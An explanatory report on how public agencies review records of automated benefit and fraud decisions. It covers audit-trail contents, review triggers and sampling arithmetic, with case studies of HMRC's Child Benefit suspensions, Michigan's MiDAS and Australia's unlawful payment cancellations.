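# How Public Agencies Review Automated Decision Records

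## What an automated decision record holds and how a review of it starts

Public agencies use software to decide who receives a benefit, which payments to stop, which tax returns to examine and which applicants go forward. Some of these systems only apply a formula from a statute. Others use machine learning, in which a program learns from past cases how to score people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide by Australia's federal complaints body for government agencies, covers both kinds, as well as software that only recommends a decision to an official.

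Each decision leaves a decision record, or log, which stores the inputs, the rule or model version the system applied, the output, anything a human did, when it happened and what notice the person received. An agency that handles 100,000 cases a year cannot reread them all without giving up much of the time the software saved. So a review needs a trigger, an event or rule that causes someone to open records, and a reader, the person or unit that examines them and judges whether the decisions were right. Both matter because, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman warns, one error in an automated system can produce a very large number of wrong decisions before anybody looks.

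### What a reader needs in order to reconstruct a decision

Suppose that a Ms Arden, who is invented, applies for a heating allowance. The allowance goes to households with an income of up to €1,500 a month, and the regulation tells the agency to leave out back pay from earlier years. The agency refuses her. A record that a reader could work from would look something like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for Ms Arden |
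|---|---|
| Inputs and their source | February income €1,620: regular pay €1,400, back pay from last year €220. From the tax authority's payroll feed, received 2 March |
| Rule and version | Income limit €1,500, with the section of the regulation. Rule set 14, in force from 1 January |
| Output and time | Refuse, 3 March, 02:14 |
| What the officer saw | Total income and a recommended refusal, no breakdown |
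| Human action | Officer 311, under delegated authority, opened the case at 09:40 and confirmed the refusal 11 seconds later |
| Notice | Standard refusal letter, posted 4 March, one month to appeal |

The first row shows that the system wrongly counted Ms Arden's back pay as income. Without it, her income is €1,400 and she qualifies. A reader can see this only because the record lists the two amounts separately. If the agency had stored only the total, the reader would have compared €1,620 with the €1,500 limit and confirmed the refusal.

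The record also needs to identify the version of the rules that the software applied. Suppose the limit rises to €1,650 in July and a reader reruns the case in September. The software now grants the allowance, and the reader wrongly concludes that the original program misapplied the limit. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) warn in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that an incomplete record can show that there is a problem and still lead the reviewer to look in the wrong place. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to link each rule to the provision it came from, and to build systems that can still run earlier versions of the rules where the law requires backdated decisions. Where a trained model scores the applications, the record needs the model's version, the score and the cut-off.

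The agency's manual may well tell officers to check the income figure against payslips. The eleven seconds suggest that officer 311 did not, and nothing on the screen gave the officer a reason to. Cobbe and colleagues, who work on law and computing at the University of Cambridge, say records must capture what actually happens, because day-to-day practice tends to differ from the written procedure. They also want records to include what the system displayed to its users and how the agency communicated the decision.

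The Commonwealth Ombudsman asks for a similar record, an "audit trail" that the system generates automatically. It should begin with the legal authority for the decision, identify every key decision point, show how the rules were applied to the facts, and name who made the final decision and when. Users must not be able to alter it. The letter to the applicant can be simpler, and staff may edit it for clarity, but a bare printout of the outcome does not count as a statement of reasons, and every element of a calculation must be available in the trail to anyone who asks. The guide's checklist is voluntary, so none of this binds Australian agencies, whereas the European Union's AI Act legally requires some logging for systems it classes as high-risk.

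Agencies also keep other logs, but an agency can have plenty of these and still be unable to reconstruct a single decision. A security log lists failed logins and software crashes. An access log lists who opened Ms Arden's file and when. Neither shows why she has no heating allowance. But if someone changed the income figure after she complained, the access log should show who did it and when, which helps the reader judge whether to trust the decision record. The Commonwealth Ombudsman includes this information in the audit trail, with a history of who created, modified and, where privacy requires it, viewed each document. Cobbe and colleagues propose recording who consulted audit material and why.

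An agency has reasons not to store everything. Storage costs money, too much detail can overwhelm a reader, and leaking a complete file on a poor household is dangerous. Cobbe and colleagues propose four tests for what to keep: the information should be accurate, proportionate, relevant to the people who will judge the decision, and comprehensible to them. Under these tests, the agency would clearly keep the €220 of back pay in the record but leave out a medical note that played no part in the refusal.

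### One decision, or the process behind it

A reader who corrects Ms Arden's income has reviewed only one decision. The agency pays her, but the software keeps adding back pay to everyone else's income.

Cobbe and colleagues use "reviewability" to describe a system whose records let an outsider review both a single decision and the process that produced it. They take the idea from English administrative law. An English judge reviewing a public body's decision asks whether the body considered the relevant information, left out the irrelevant, and got its facts right, but, with some exceptions such as discrimination, not whether the outcome was right. A reviewer can ask similar questions about an automated system at many points, and most of them don't require understanding a model's inner workings. The reviewer can learn much from which factors the designers chose, what data went in and how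 officials used the output.

The framework divides the life of a system into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. In the heating allowance case, commissioning covers why the agency chose the payroll feed and whether its contract lets it inspect the supplier's work. Model building covers whether anyone tested a case that included back pay. A system that applies fixed rules has no model to train, but somebody still wrote and tested the rules. Decision-making covers Ms Arden's record, everyone else's, and what followed from each decision. Investigation covers what earlier checks found and what anyone did about it.

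Only the third of those stages leaves traces in decision records. A reader could go through every refusal of the year and still not learn why the programmers counted back pay, because the reason was recorded in a specification or the minutes of a meeting, if it was recorded at all. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people who built the system did not think to write such things down.

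Their paper proposes a framework but does not report a trial of it, so how much it would cost an agency and how much more a reviewer would find with it are still unknown. They also acknowledge that records achieve little unless there is a body with the power to act on them.

### What starts a review

Four kinds of trigger cover most of the ways in which an agency comes to open its records.

A complaint trigger starts a review when an affected person, an adviser, a journalist or a tribunal objects to a decision. For example, Ms Arden writes a letter and an officer pulls her file. An anomaly trigger starts a review when a record or statistic departs from what the agency expected, such as when refusals in one district double within a week. Under periodic sampling, reviewers open a set number of records at fixed intervals, whether or not anything seems wrong. A formal audit is an examination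 by an internal or external auditor, with a mandate, stated criteria and a written report.

In practice, the triggers for a review overlap. An auditor may draw a sample. Complaints can also reveal an anomaly, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends using complaints data for monitoring. Twenty letters about back pay in a month are an anomaly, even if each looks like a dispute over a single case.

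An older distinction from political science sorts these triggers by who looks for problems. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) separates "police patrols" from "fire alarms" in the United States Congress's oversight of federal agencies. Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *The Bureaucracy*, describe patrols as "centralized, active, and direct", and costly because members of Congress read documents, commission studies and hold hearings. With fire alarms, Congress relies on citizens and interest groups to watch the agencies and gives them the means to do so, such as access to information and standing to challenge a decision in court. On this account, legislators prefer alarms because other people bear most of the cost and legislators spend time only on matters their voters care about.

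*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) later defined the two terms more precisely. In a patrol, the overseer gathers information first-hand, which takes time and effort and undoes part of the gain from delegating the work to specialists. In an alarm, the overseer receives a signal from someone who already has the information, either an outsider or a member of the agency's staff. That person has interests of their own and may mislead the overseer.

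Periodic sampling and formal audits are police patrols, and complaints are fire alarms. The anomaly trigger has features of both, because someone has to pay for staff or software to watch the figures, but nobody opens a record until a signal arrives. An overseer can also use both methods. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, the legislature can use patrols, alarms, both or neither.

The comparison between Congress and a benefits office is imperfect. Congress is separate from the agencies it watches, whereas Ms Arden's complaint may well go first to the agency that refused her. Magazinnik counters the 1984 article with the political scientist Rachel Potter's objection that agencies respond to oversight procedures and can turn them to their own advantage. An agency that designs its own complaint form, for example, has some control over how easy it is to complain. Claimants are also individuals rather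 than trade associations with lawyers, and someone who has lost a heating allowance may have no idea that the refusal was wrong. Lupia and McCubbins worry mostly about alarms that mislead. For automated benefit decisions, missing complaints seem the bigger danger, because a groundless complaint only requires the agency to look at a file once, while a fault that nobody complains about can continue for years.

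### The chance of finding a fault

Whatever triggers the review, a fault is corrected only if someone selects a record that contains it, the reader recognises it, and someone with authority over the system then acts.

For a random sample the first two steps are a matter of arithmetic. A random sample is one that the agency draws by chance with known probabilities, and this is what allows it to project the findings to all its decisions; a stack of files that a manager picked out will not support that. Let *p* be the error rate, the share of all decisions that contain the fault. Let *s* be the reader sensitivity, the probability that a reader who opens a faulty record recognises the fault. A single random record then yields a recognised fault with probability *ps*, and yields nothing with probability 1 − *ps*. The chance that *n* records all yield nothing is (1 − *ps*)^*n*. So the chance that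 the sample shows at least one recognised fault is

1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*

Veterinary researchers use the same reasoning when they test animals for disease. *Prevalence of Mycobacterium avium in Slaughter Pigs* multiplies the true infection rate by the test's sensitivity to calculate how likely 36 blood samples are to reveal an infected herd. The formula ignores false alarms by the reader and assumes the sample is small relative to the whole. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* gives a fuller formula for imperfect tests on a limited population, but population size makes almost no difference when the sample is a few hundred records out of 100,000.

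Suppose Ms Arden's agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and its reviewers read a random sample of 300. A fault in 1% of decisions would affect 1,000 people. If the reviewers recognise every fault they see, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one in the sample. If they recognise half, the chance falls to 78%, and they would have to read about 600 records to bring it back to 95%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a shortcut for this calculation, intended for surgeons who had seen no deaths in a series of operations and were tempted to report a risk of zero. When an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*. For 300 records with no errors found, that limit is 1%, so there could still be 1,000 wrong decisions a year, even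 if readers catch every error in the records they review (*s* = 1). Under the same assumption, the rule also gives the sample size an agency needs, which is about 3/*p* records for a 95% chance of catching a fault with error rate *p*. The 3 arises because (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to *e*^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3.

A negative result therefore means only that any problem is probably rarer than some threshold. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, a study of surveillance for an animal disease, interprets negative findings against a "minimum detectable prevalence", the lowest rate that the testing would probably have detected. An agency that publishes a clean sample without such a figure tells the public little about how common problems could still be.

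A small sample can miss a rare error. An error in 0.05% of decisions harms 50 people a year, but a sample of 300 records has only a 14% chance of including one. To raise that chance to 95%, the agency would need to read about 6,000 records, twenty times as many.

Faults concentrated in a small group cause a different difficulty, because readers may see a faulty record without recognizing the pattern. Suppose seasonal workers make up 2% of applicants and the system gets 30% of their cases wrong, which comes to 600 wrong decisions. A random sample of 300 contains about six seasonal workers, about two of them with faulty records. Readers who miss nothing have an 84% chance of seeing at least one of these faults. But two faulty records among 300 look like ordinary mistakes, and six people are too few to estimate the group's error rate.

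The remedy is a stratified sample, in which the agency samples randomly within each group so that small groups supply enough records to study. If it draws 100 records from the seasonal workers, it will find about 30 faulty ones, and the pattern is hard to miss. But if the total stays at 300, only 200 records remain for everybody else, and the chance of catching an error that affects 1% of them falls from 95% to 87%. To project the results to all decisions, the agency also has to weight the records, since each one sampled from the seasonal workers represents 20 decisions and each of the others represents 490. Above all, someone must have thought of seasonal workers as a group beforehand, and the records must identify them.

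Reviewers cannot find some errors by sampling, however many records they read. Suppose that the law requires the agency to average income over a year, but the software and the readers' checklist both use a single month. Every record contains the error, so *p* is 1. But readers using that checklist cannot detect it, so *s* is 0 and the formula gives zero for any *n*. A full re-review of all 100,000 decisions would not find it either. This is a shared-assumption error, one that reviewers miss because they apply the same mistaken rule as the system. It happened in Australia, where the routine checks on an automated system for cancelling payments made the same legal mistake as the system.

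The third step, action, has no formula, but the effect of habitually dismissing the first bad file as a one-off can be calculated. The monitoring scheme for slaughter pigs uses a minimum of two positive samples. An agency that likewise waited for a second bad file would react to a 1% error with probability 80% instead of 95%, again assuming perfect readers. If nobody has the job of reacting, the probability is zero, however good the sample was.

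Complaints select records differently. If the earlier fault in 1% of decisions is a wrongful refusal, and 2% of the people it harms complain, the agency receives 20 complaints. For the rare fault that harms 50 people, it can expect one complaint, and the chance of receiving at least one is 64%, compared with 14% for the sample. A complaint can also raise the reader's sensitivity, because it often indicates where the fault might be. Ms Arden wrote in her letter that €220 of the money was back pay, so an officer who would have passed her file in a routine check now knows where to look. An adviser who disputes the rule itself may even expose a shared-assumption error.

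Whether people complain depends on the direction of the error. If the same 1% error pays 1,000 people money they aren't entitled to, none of them is likely to write in, but a random sample still has a 95% chance of finding the error. Complaints are also a poor guide to how many people were harmed, because those who complain are not a random sample of those affected. Twenty letters would mean 1,000 people harmed if 2% of them complain, but only 200 if 10% do, and the agency can't tell from the letters which rate applies.

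## Complaints: Child Benefit payments stopped in the United Kingdom

In the autumn of 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the United Kingdom's tax authority, stopped Child Benefit payments to 23,794 people because flight records suggested they had moved abroad. About 60% of them still qualified. HMRC learned this mostly from the growing number of claimants who phoned, and from the journalists and Members of Parliament who took up their cases. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

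Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, and in 2026–27 it pays £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further one. With some exceptions, the claimant has to live in the UK. HMRC checks this when someone first applies but may hear nothing more until the child turns 16, so it relies on parents to report that they have left, and some don't. HMRC estimated that it overpaid £270 million of Child Benefit in 2024–25, or 2% of what it spent, and unreported moves abroad were among the most common causes. A parent who keeps receiving the money abroad has no reason to complain, so HMRC had to find these cases some other way.

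### From a flight record to a stopped payment

HMRC used data matching, which compared two sets of records under a fixed rule, rather than machine learning. It sent claimants' names, National Insurance numbers, dates of birth and addresses to the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The Home Office searched for them in its airline data and returned the names of those who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or longer. HMRC staff removed some of these cases and opened an enquiry into each of the rest. They suspended the payment at once and posted a letter that gave the claimant a month to prove UK residence. They restored the payment if the evidence satisfied them and ended it if it didn't or if the claimant didn't reply. A claimant whose payment ended could ask HMRC to reconsider or could appeal.

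The airline data had gaps that both departments knew about. Most of it came from Advance Passenger Information, which carriers send before departure, so it includes people who cancelled their trip or missed the flight. The UK does not collect border control data from people who leave, and the systems the Home Office uses to share data hold no border data on people who enter. Someone who flew out and came home by ferry could therefore look like an emigrant. The Home Office told HMRC to treat a match as a starting point for enquiries, not as proof.

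HMRC's main safeguard was its own payroll data. Under Pay As You Earn (PAYE), employers report wages and tax to HMRC, so HMRC can often see whether a person still has a job in the UK. In the pilot, experienced staff looked up each match before they contacted anyone. If the person had kept working in the UK during or after the supposed absence, HMRC dropped the case and kept paying. The check took some judgement, since a company director may draw a UK salary while living abroad. It could not help the self-employed.

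HMRC told the National Audit Office that it made no automated decisions, because a member of staff acted at each suspension and each termination. But after HMRC moved the payroll check, staff stopped payments without first checking whether the claimant had a UK job. The same risk would exist if a trained model had produced the list of suspects. The amount of checking HMRC did between receiving a name and stopping a payment mattered most.

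### The pilot and what changed after it

The Digital Economy Act, which gave HMRC the legal power to use the travel data, requires a pilot. HMRC ran one from March to December 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. Staff removed 79 for reasons such as government service abroad and another 527 after the payroll check, which left 3,656 enquiries. HMRC found 61% of these claimants ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and estimated that it had prevented about £15 million in wrong payments. It took the high rate as support for suspending payments before asking questions, although it had suspended payments to 1,411 people who were eligible.

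Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports that the pilot removed 2,600 people, whereas the National Audit Office later counted 2,245. *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, from the Belfast investigative news site The Detail, reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal. Taking 14% from 2,600 leaves about 2,240, so appeals probably account for the difference. If so, the pilot's success rate looked higher at first partly because some people had not yet objected.

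At a workshop in May 2025 with operations staff, analysts and policy staff, HMRC moved the payroll check from the start of the enquiry to the end. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff from tax credits, a benefit that had just closed, but they became available late, so it used temporary staff instead. It judged the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff. As a result, a parent with a steady job in the UK would lose the benefit before HMRC checked payroll records for the job.

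HMRC also used the workshop to lengthen the letter to people who had flown to the European Economic Area, which is the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Some people who move there remain entitled to Child Benefit under the Brexit Withdrawal Agreement, and HMRC had learned from the pilot that it needed more information to identify them. The new form had 73 questions, compared with 14 in the pilot. HMRC did not test the form, and sent it to every traveller to those countries, whatever their nationality. HMRC believes that these travellers made up most of the people in the rollout, but it could not give the National Audit Office a number because it could not easily extract the data.

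The third change, which HMRC had not planned, was to the period of travel searched. The Home Office searched the previous 12 months for the pilot but five years for the rollout, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The share of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot, so HMRC saw no sign of a change.

A match rate measures how many people a search returns but doesn't show when they travelled. A five-year search might be expected to return more people than a one-year search, and the National Audit Office does not explain why this one didn't. But counting the matches by year of departure would have revealed the longer search period, as would a single file, if the reader knew that the search should cover 12 months. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports that Simon Pilbrow took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023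 and got his letter two years later. In the BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*, Eve Craven says hers arrived about 18 months after a five-day trip to New York. Both trips were too old for the pilot's search. The longer period also made HMRC more likely to question parents about an absence that had ended before their child was born.

A cross-government board oversees data sharing under the Act. In the summer of 2025, it approved the wider rollout based on a pilot that included the payroll check as a safeguard. HMRC had already decided to move the check but did not tell the board. In HMRC's view, the check was an internal matter that came after the data was shared, and no rule required it to report changes made after the pilot. The board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear about major changes.

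### How the fault surfaced

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August and sharply increased the number from the middle of September. The National Audit Office's weekly figures show how the calls followed:

| Week beginning | New enquiries | Open enquiries | Calls handled | Calls per 100 open enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 312 | 871 | 85 | 10 |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4 |
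| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 13 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 13 |
| 3 November | 0 | 15,015 | 2,803 | 19 |

HMRC expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, so the total number of calls alone was no warning. The ratio in the last column is more useful. It rose at the start of October, about two weeks before HMRC saw that it had to act. That rise is easier to interpret in hindsight, though, because the ratio had already reached 10 in August, when there were few cases, and then fallen.

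HMRC pointed out to the National Audit Office that complaints about Child Benefit as a whole had not risen, so the number of formal complaints did not reveal the problem. But a parent who phones to say she never left the country is objecting to the decision, even if staff don't record the call as a complaint. An agency that counts only formal complaints can miss thousands of objections that its own staff have answered.

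HMRC's main performance measures were the numbers of compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses it had prevented. It had no direct measures or targets for claimants' experience, and it later could not calculate how long people had waited to get their payments back. The compliance measures were also slow, because a case has no result until HMRC closes it, and claimants had a month to reply. Marks (2026), a letter from HMRC's chief executive to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, shows that by the end of October HMRC had opened all 23,794 cases but closed only about 3,000.

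HMRC had postponed its payroll check, but running it on a small random sample could have given the answer sooner. HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries before 15 September, and the later check cleared 22% of everyone in the rollout. If those early cases were typical, a reviewer with no statistical training could have looked up the payroll records of 50 of them and found about 11 people with UK jobs.

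The first pattern visible outside HMRC was in Northern Ireland. Many people there fly from Dublin, which is often cheaper, and there are no routine passport checks on the land border. The Detail interviewed a Belfast mother, whom it calls Maria. She had flown from Belfast to Italy in May 2025 and returned through Dublin, and HMRC wrote that it had no record of her return. Dáire Hughes, a Member of Parliament for a border constituency, was representing 14 families with frozen payments. Similar cases soon appeared in the rest of the UK, and The Detail and the *Guardian* reported on them together.

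Maria's complaint included her route home, which HMRC did not know. The cases also came from one place and shared one explanation, which made the fault easier to recognise than it would have been in scattered files. Welfare advisers might have made the connection earlier, since they see many claimants, but few knew the scheme existed. HMRC had mentioned its plans to advice groups at one online meeting in January 2025, for which there were no minutes. An adviser wrote to HMRC in October because journalists had begun to ask her organisation about flight records. She could not remember the check being mentioned at any earlier forum.

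In a written answer titled *Child Benefit*, Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) says HMRC learned in mid-October what removing the payroll check had done. Yet HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week. About two in five of all cases in the rollout date from that week and the one before.

HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October. By then the Treasury Committee was also asking questions. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2025) records that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, asked in the Commons on 4 November what data HMRC had relied on. The National Audit Office credits HMRC with changing the process within two to four weeks of the first problems. HMRC set up a team to take calls, let people confirm their residence by telephone without documents, apologised, and allowed four more weeks for replies. It also brought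 back a simpler payroll check and applied it to every open enquiry.

### What the re-examination found

HMRC trained the new staff to do this simpler check, and by mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments. Staff went through the remaining cases one at a time. The National Audit Office compared the results as of April 2026 with the pilot's. It used all the matches HMRC investigated as the base, including those the payroll check removed, because that check came at different points in the two exercises.

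| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before any suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Moving the payroll check cannot by itself explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both figures include the people the check cleared. HMRC attributes the fall to its decision to accept confirmation by telephone, and the National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of evidence. The second payroll check was also less strict than the first. So some of the people HMRC cleared may really have left. The accidental extension to five years may also have brought in weaker matches, but no published figure separates these effects.

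The move does explain who lost money in the meantime. Of the people HMRC investigated, 34% in the pilot and 59% in the rollout (14,156 people) were eligible but had their payments suspended. The National Audit Office's press release for the investigation, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, gives the number of eligible claimants as "over 8000". That seems to leave out the 5,327 people whom the payroll check cleared after HMRC had suspended their payments.

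It is also uncertain whether everyone in the ineligible group was actually ineligible. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and neither Marks nor the National Audit Office separates them from people whose evidence HMRC did not accept. Some who did not reply may have been living in the UK but never opened the letter, or gave up when asked for bank statements and a doctor's letter. A complaint can't correct such an error unless the person eventually complains.

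HMRC struggled to count its own cases. In January 2026 it told the Treasury Committee that it had wrongly suspended at least 71% of the claims, and in March it lowered the figure to about 60%. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of the March letter, explains that the earlier figures had wrongly included cases that HMRC had assessed but never opened. The reported number of people affected in Northern Ireland rose from 346 to about 800. HMRC would have had trouble drawing a proper random sample of its records because it did not have a reliable list of them.

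The order in which cases closed also distorted the early results. According to Marks, 8% of closed cases were ineligible at the end of December, 41% at the end of February and 39% in late July. Eligible people had good reason to answer quickly and get their money back, while the others took longer or did not answer. The December figure therefore made the exercise look far less accurate than it turned out to be. HMRC had overestimated the ineligible share, predicting 64% in an internal document that The Detail obtained.

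By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 people as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, with about 100 cases still open. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people (90%) were eligible, compared with about 60% elsewhere. Complaints quickly revealed this group, although it made up only 3.5% of the rollout and a random sample of 300 cases would have included about ten of its members.

### The audits and HMRC's defence

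HMRC commissioned an internal audit after the problems emerged, and the audit reported in December 2025. The auditors found that the exercise had no senior responsible owner, the named official who answers for a system and approves major changes to it. It also had no committee responsible for approving the move from pilot to routine operation. Staff at the May workshop had felt empowered to move the payroll check, and they did not need agreement from anyone above them. The auditors also found no formal assessment of the risks of that decision. HMRC's customer service specialists had not helped write the letters.

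The National Audit Office started its own investigation later and did its fieldwork between February and May 2026. It read business cases, data-sharing agreements and letters, interviewed officials, and watched staff process cases. It did not examine individual claims or assess the quality of the Home Office's travel data, and it used HMRC's unaudited case figures. The investigation explains well how the process went wrong, but it did not independently check whether the 9,010 people HMRC found ineligible really were.

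Both audits began after the public had objected, so neither caught the fault before it did harm. They did find causes that no complaint could have revealed, such as the staffing problem behind the May decision, which a parent in Belfast could hardly have known about.

HMRC first defends the rollout by pointing to its savings, which it estimates at £60 million gross. That is less than half of the £128 million it had assumed for the first year, when it expected to find more than twice as many ineligible claims. The £60 million works out at about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or over four years of payments for one child, so it must count more than a single year's benefit. HMRC had also considered asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility from time to time instead of using targeted checks, but thought it fairer to trouble fewer than 1% of claimants with what it called a "small additional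 administrational burden".

That argument has some merit. The rollout found thousands of people who, on HMRC's evidence, were receiving money they were not entitled to, and complaints would have revealed almost none of them. But HMRC assessed the burden of filling in a form and gave too little thought to the weeks without income. Some parents told journalists they were distressed at suddenly losing the money and having to send in private records to get it back.

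HMRC also points to low numbers of complaints and small compensation payments. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in total to 51 people, about one in 280 of the eligible people whose payments it suspended. But HMRC paid only people who could show financial loss or distress, and the complaint figures cover all Child Benefit compliance work, so a rise in one part of it could be hard to see. Over the same period HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about this exercise alone. The low totals could mean that HMRC fixed the problem effectively, since most people had their money back by the end of the year, or equally that people were relieved to be paid again and did not want to fill in another form.

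### The second rollout

HMRC started again in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week, and raised this to 100 in the second half of April. It now writes first and suspends a payment only if it gets no reply within a month. It has also moved the payroll check back to the start of the process. The Home Office has added ferry and rail journeys to the search. HMRC at first left out everyone in Northern Ireland, but now leaves out only those who travelled to Ireland, after finding that those who travelled elsewhere were about as likely to be ineligible as people in the rest of the UK.

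During this trial period, a separate team checked the handling of every case. Staff also phoned and texted claimants to ask whether they understood the letters, which can reach people who would not have called. The changes help self-employed parents less because the payroll check can't clear them, and The Detail notes that the same is true of people who live on benefits.

The Public Accounts Committee opened a further parliamentary inquiry, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), following the National Audit Office's work, with evidence due by 3 July. In his letter of 2 September, Marks accepted all the recommendations and said the exercise had become routine business. HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July. At 100 a week it would have opened about 2,100 at most, so the pace must have risen well above that. It had closed about 650 cases and found almost half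 of the people ineligible. This is better than the 39% in the first rollout, and the final share will be higher still if the ineligible cases again take longer to close.

Marks also expects the exercise to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government had forecast. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is discussing with the Home Office a search over a longer period of travel. HMRC has searched a longer period before, but unintentionally. This time it promises to exclude absences from before the claim began and to avoid investigating anyone twice for the same risk.

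### When people do not see the accusation

Parents in the UK noticed when their payments stopped, but many people in Michigan did not learn of the decision against them until it was too late to object. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system named MiDAS to detect fraud. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records under fixed rules, so it too was not machine learning. Where the records disagreed, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work. If the person did not answer, the system could record a finding of fraud without a human decision. The agency then demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount. Some people first learned of the finding when the state seized their tax refund, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

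Individual objections were therefore a poor trigger for a full re-review. It took a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, and pressure from the federal government to make the agency reread every finding in the affected set. According to results the agency announced in August 2017, the set contained 62,784 findings of fraud. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them alone, and the agency reversed about 85% of these. Staff had been involved in the other 22,589, and the agency reversed about 44% of those. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*.

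The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much the staff helped, because the cases they handled may have differed from the rest. But having a person somewhere in the process was a weak safeguard, since more than two in five of those findings were also overturned. HMRC's staff likewise took part in every suspension.

Michigan could have discovered that MiDAS was failing without rereading 62,784 cases. With 85% of the system's unaided findings wrong, a random sample of ten would have contained eight or nine errors, and an agency that read ten a month could have switched the system off in 2013. The agency still had to read each person's file to know whom to repay, including people who never complained, because a sample could show only that about 34,000 of the unaided findings were wrong.

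## Routine quality checks: unlawful payment cancellations in Australia

Two Australian federal agencies unlawfully cancelled unemployment payments for more than two years. Both ran routine quality checks, but the checks missed a fault present in every one of these cancellations because the staff doing them misunderstood the law in the same way as the people running the system. Reading a few files a month would have exposed MiDAS, but it would not have worked in Australia for this reason. External lawyers noticed the fault while advising on something else. The fullest account is the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025).

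### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

The Targeted Compliance Framework, in force since July 2018, penalises job seekers on income support who miss required tasks, such as attending appointments or applying for a minimum number of jobs. For most of them, a private company under government contract (a "provider") sets the tasks and records a demerit when someone misses one without a valid reason. After five demerits, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, interviews the person to check whether the tasks are suitable. If it decides the person can manage them, the person enters the Penalty Zone. There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks' payment. The third leads to cancellation, after which the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

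Services Australia applies the penalties, while the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the computer system. The system follows fixed rules and does not use machine learning. Every cancellation involved an officer at Services Australia, who talked to the job seeker after a third failure and decided whether to accept the excuse. If the officer rejected it and recorded the failure, the system cancelled the payment immediately.

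Until April 2022 this matched the law. Under the Social Security (Administration) Act, the Secretary of DEWR "must" impose the penalty if a person had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse, so an officer who had rejected the excuse had nothing left to decide. An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 changed "must" to "may". From then on, the officer also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response to this person's failure. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

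The system kept cancelling payments as before. It gave officers no opportunity to consider the further question, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that they did not consider it on their own initiative.

The mistake began while DEWR was preparing the bill. DEWR believed the new wording would bring the law closer to what staff already did, so it planned no changes to procedures or software. Its policy team assumed its lawyers knew how much of the process was automated, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the wording meant. The lawyers later said the amendment was never designed to support automated decisions.

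In April 2021, a year before the fault began, Services Australia asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. DEWR met with the agency four days later and repeated that the bill would support existing processes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no evidence that Services Australia raised further concerns, and the agency had no record of how it had considered the effect on automatic cancellations.

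The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), records 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the providers' services. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically under a separate provision after the Secretary decided to pause cancellations.

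Four weeks without income is a severe penalty for people on such low payments. The standard payment was A$715 to A$837 a fortnight, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman cites research that puts the poverty line for a single adult at A$978.

### What each check compared the decision with

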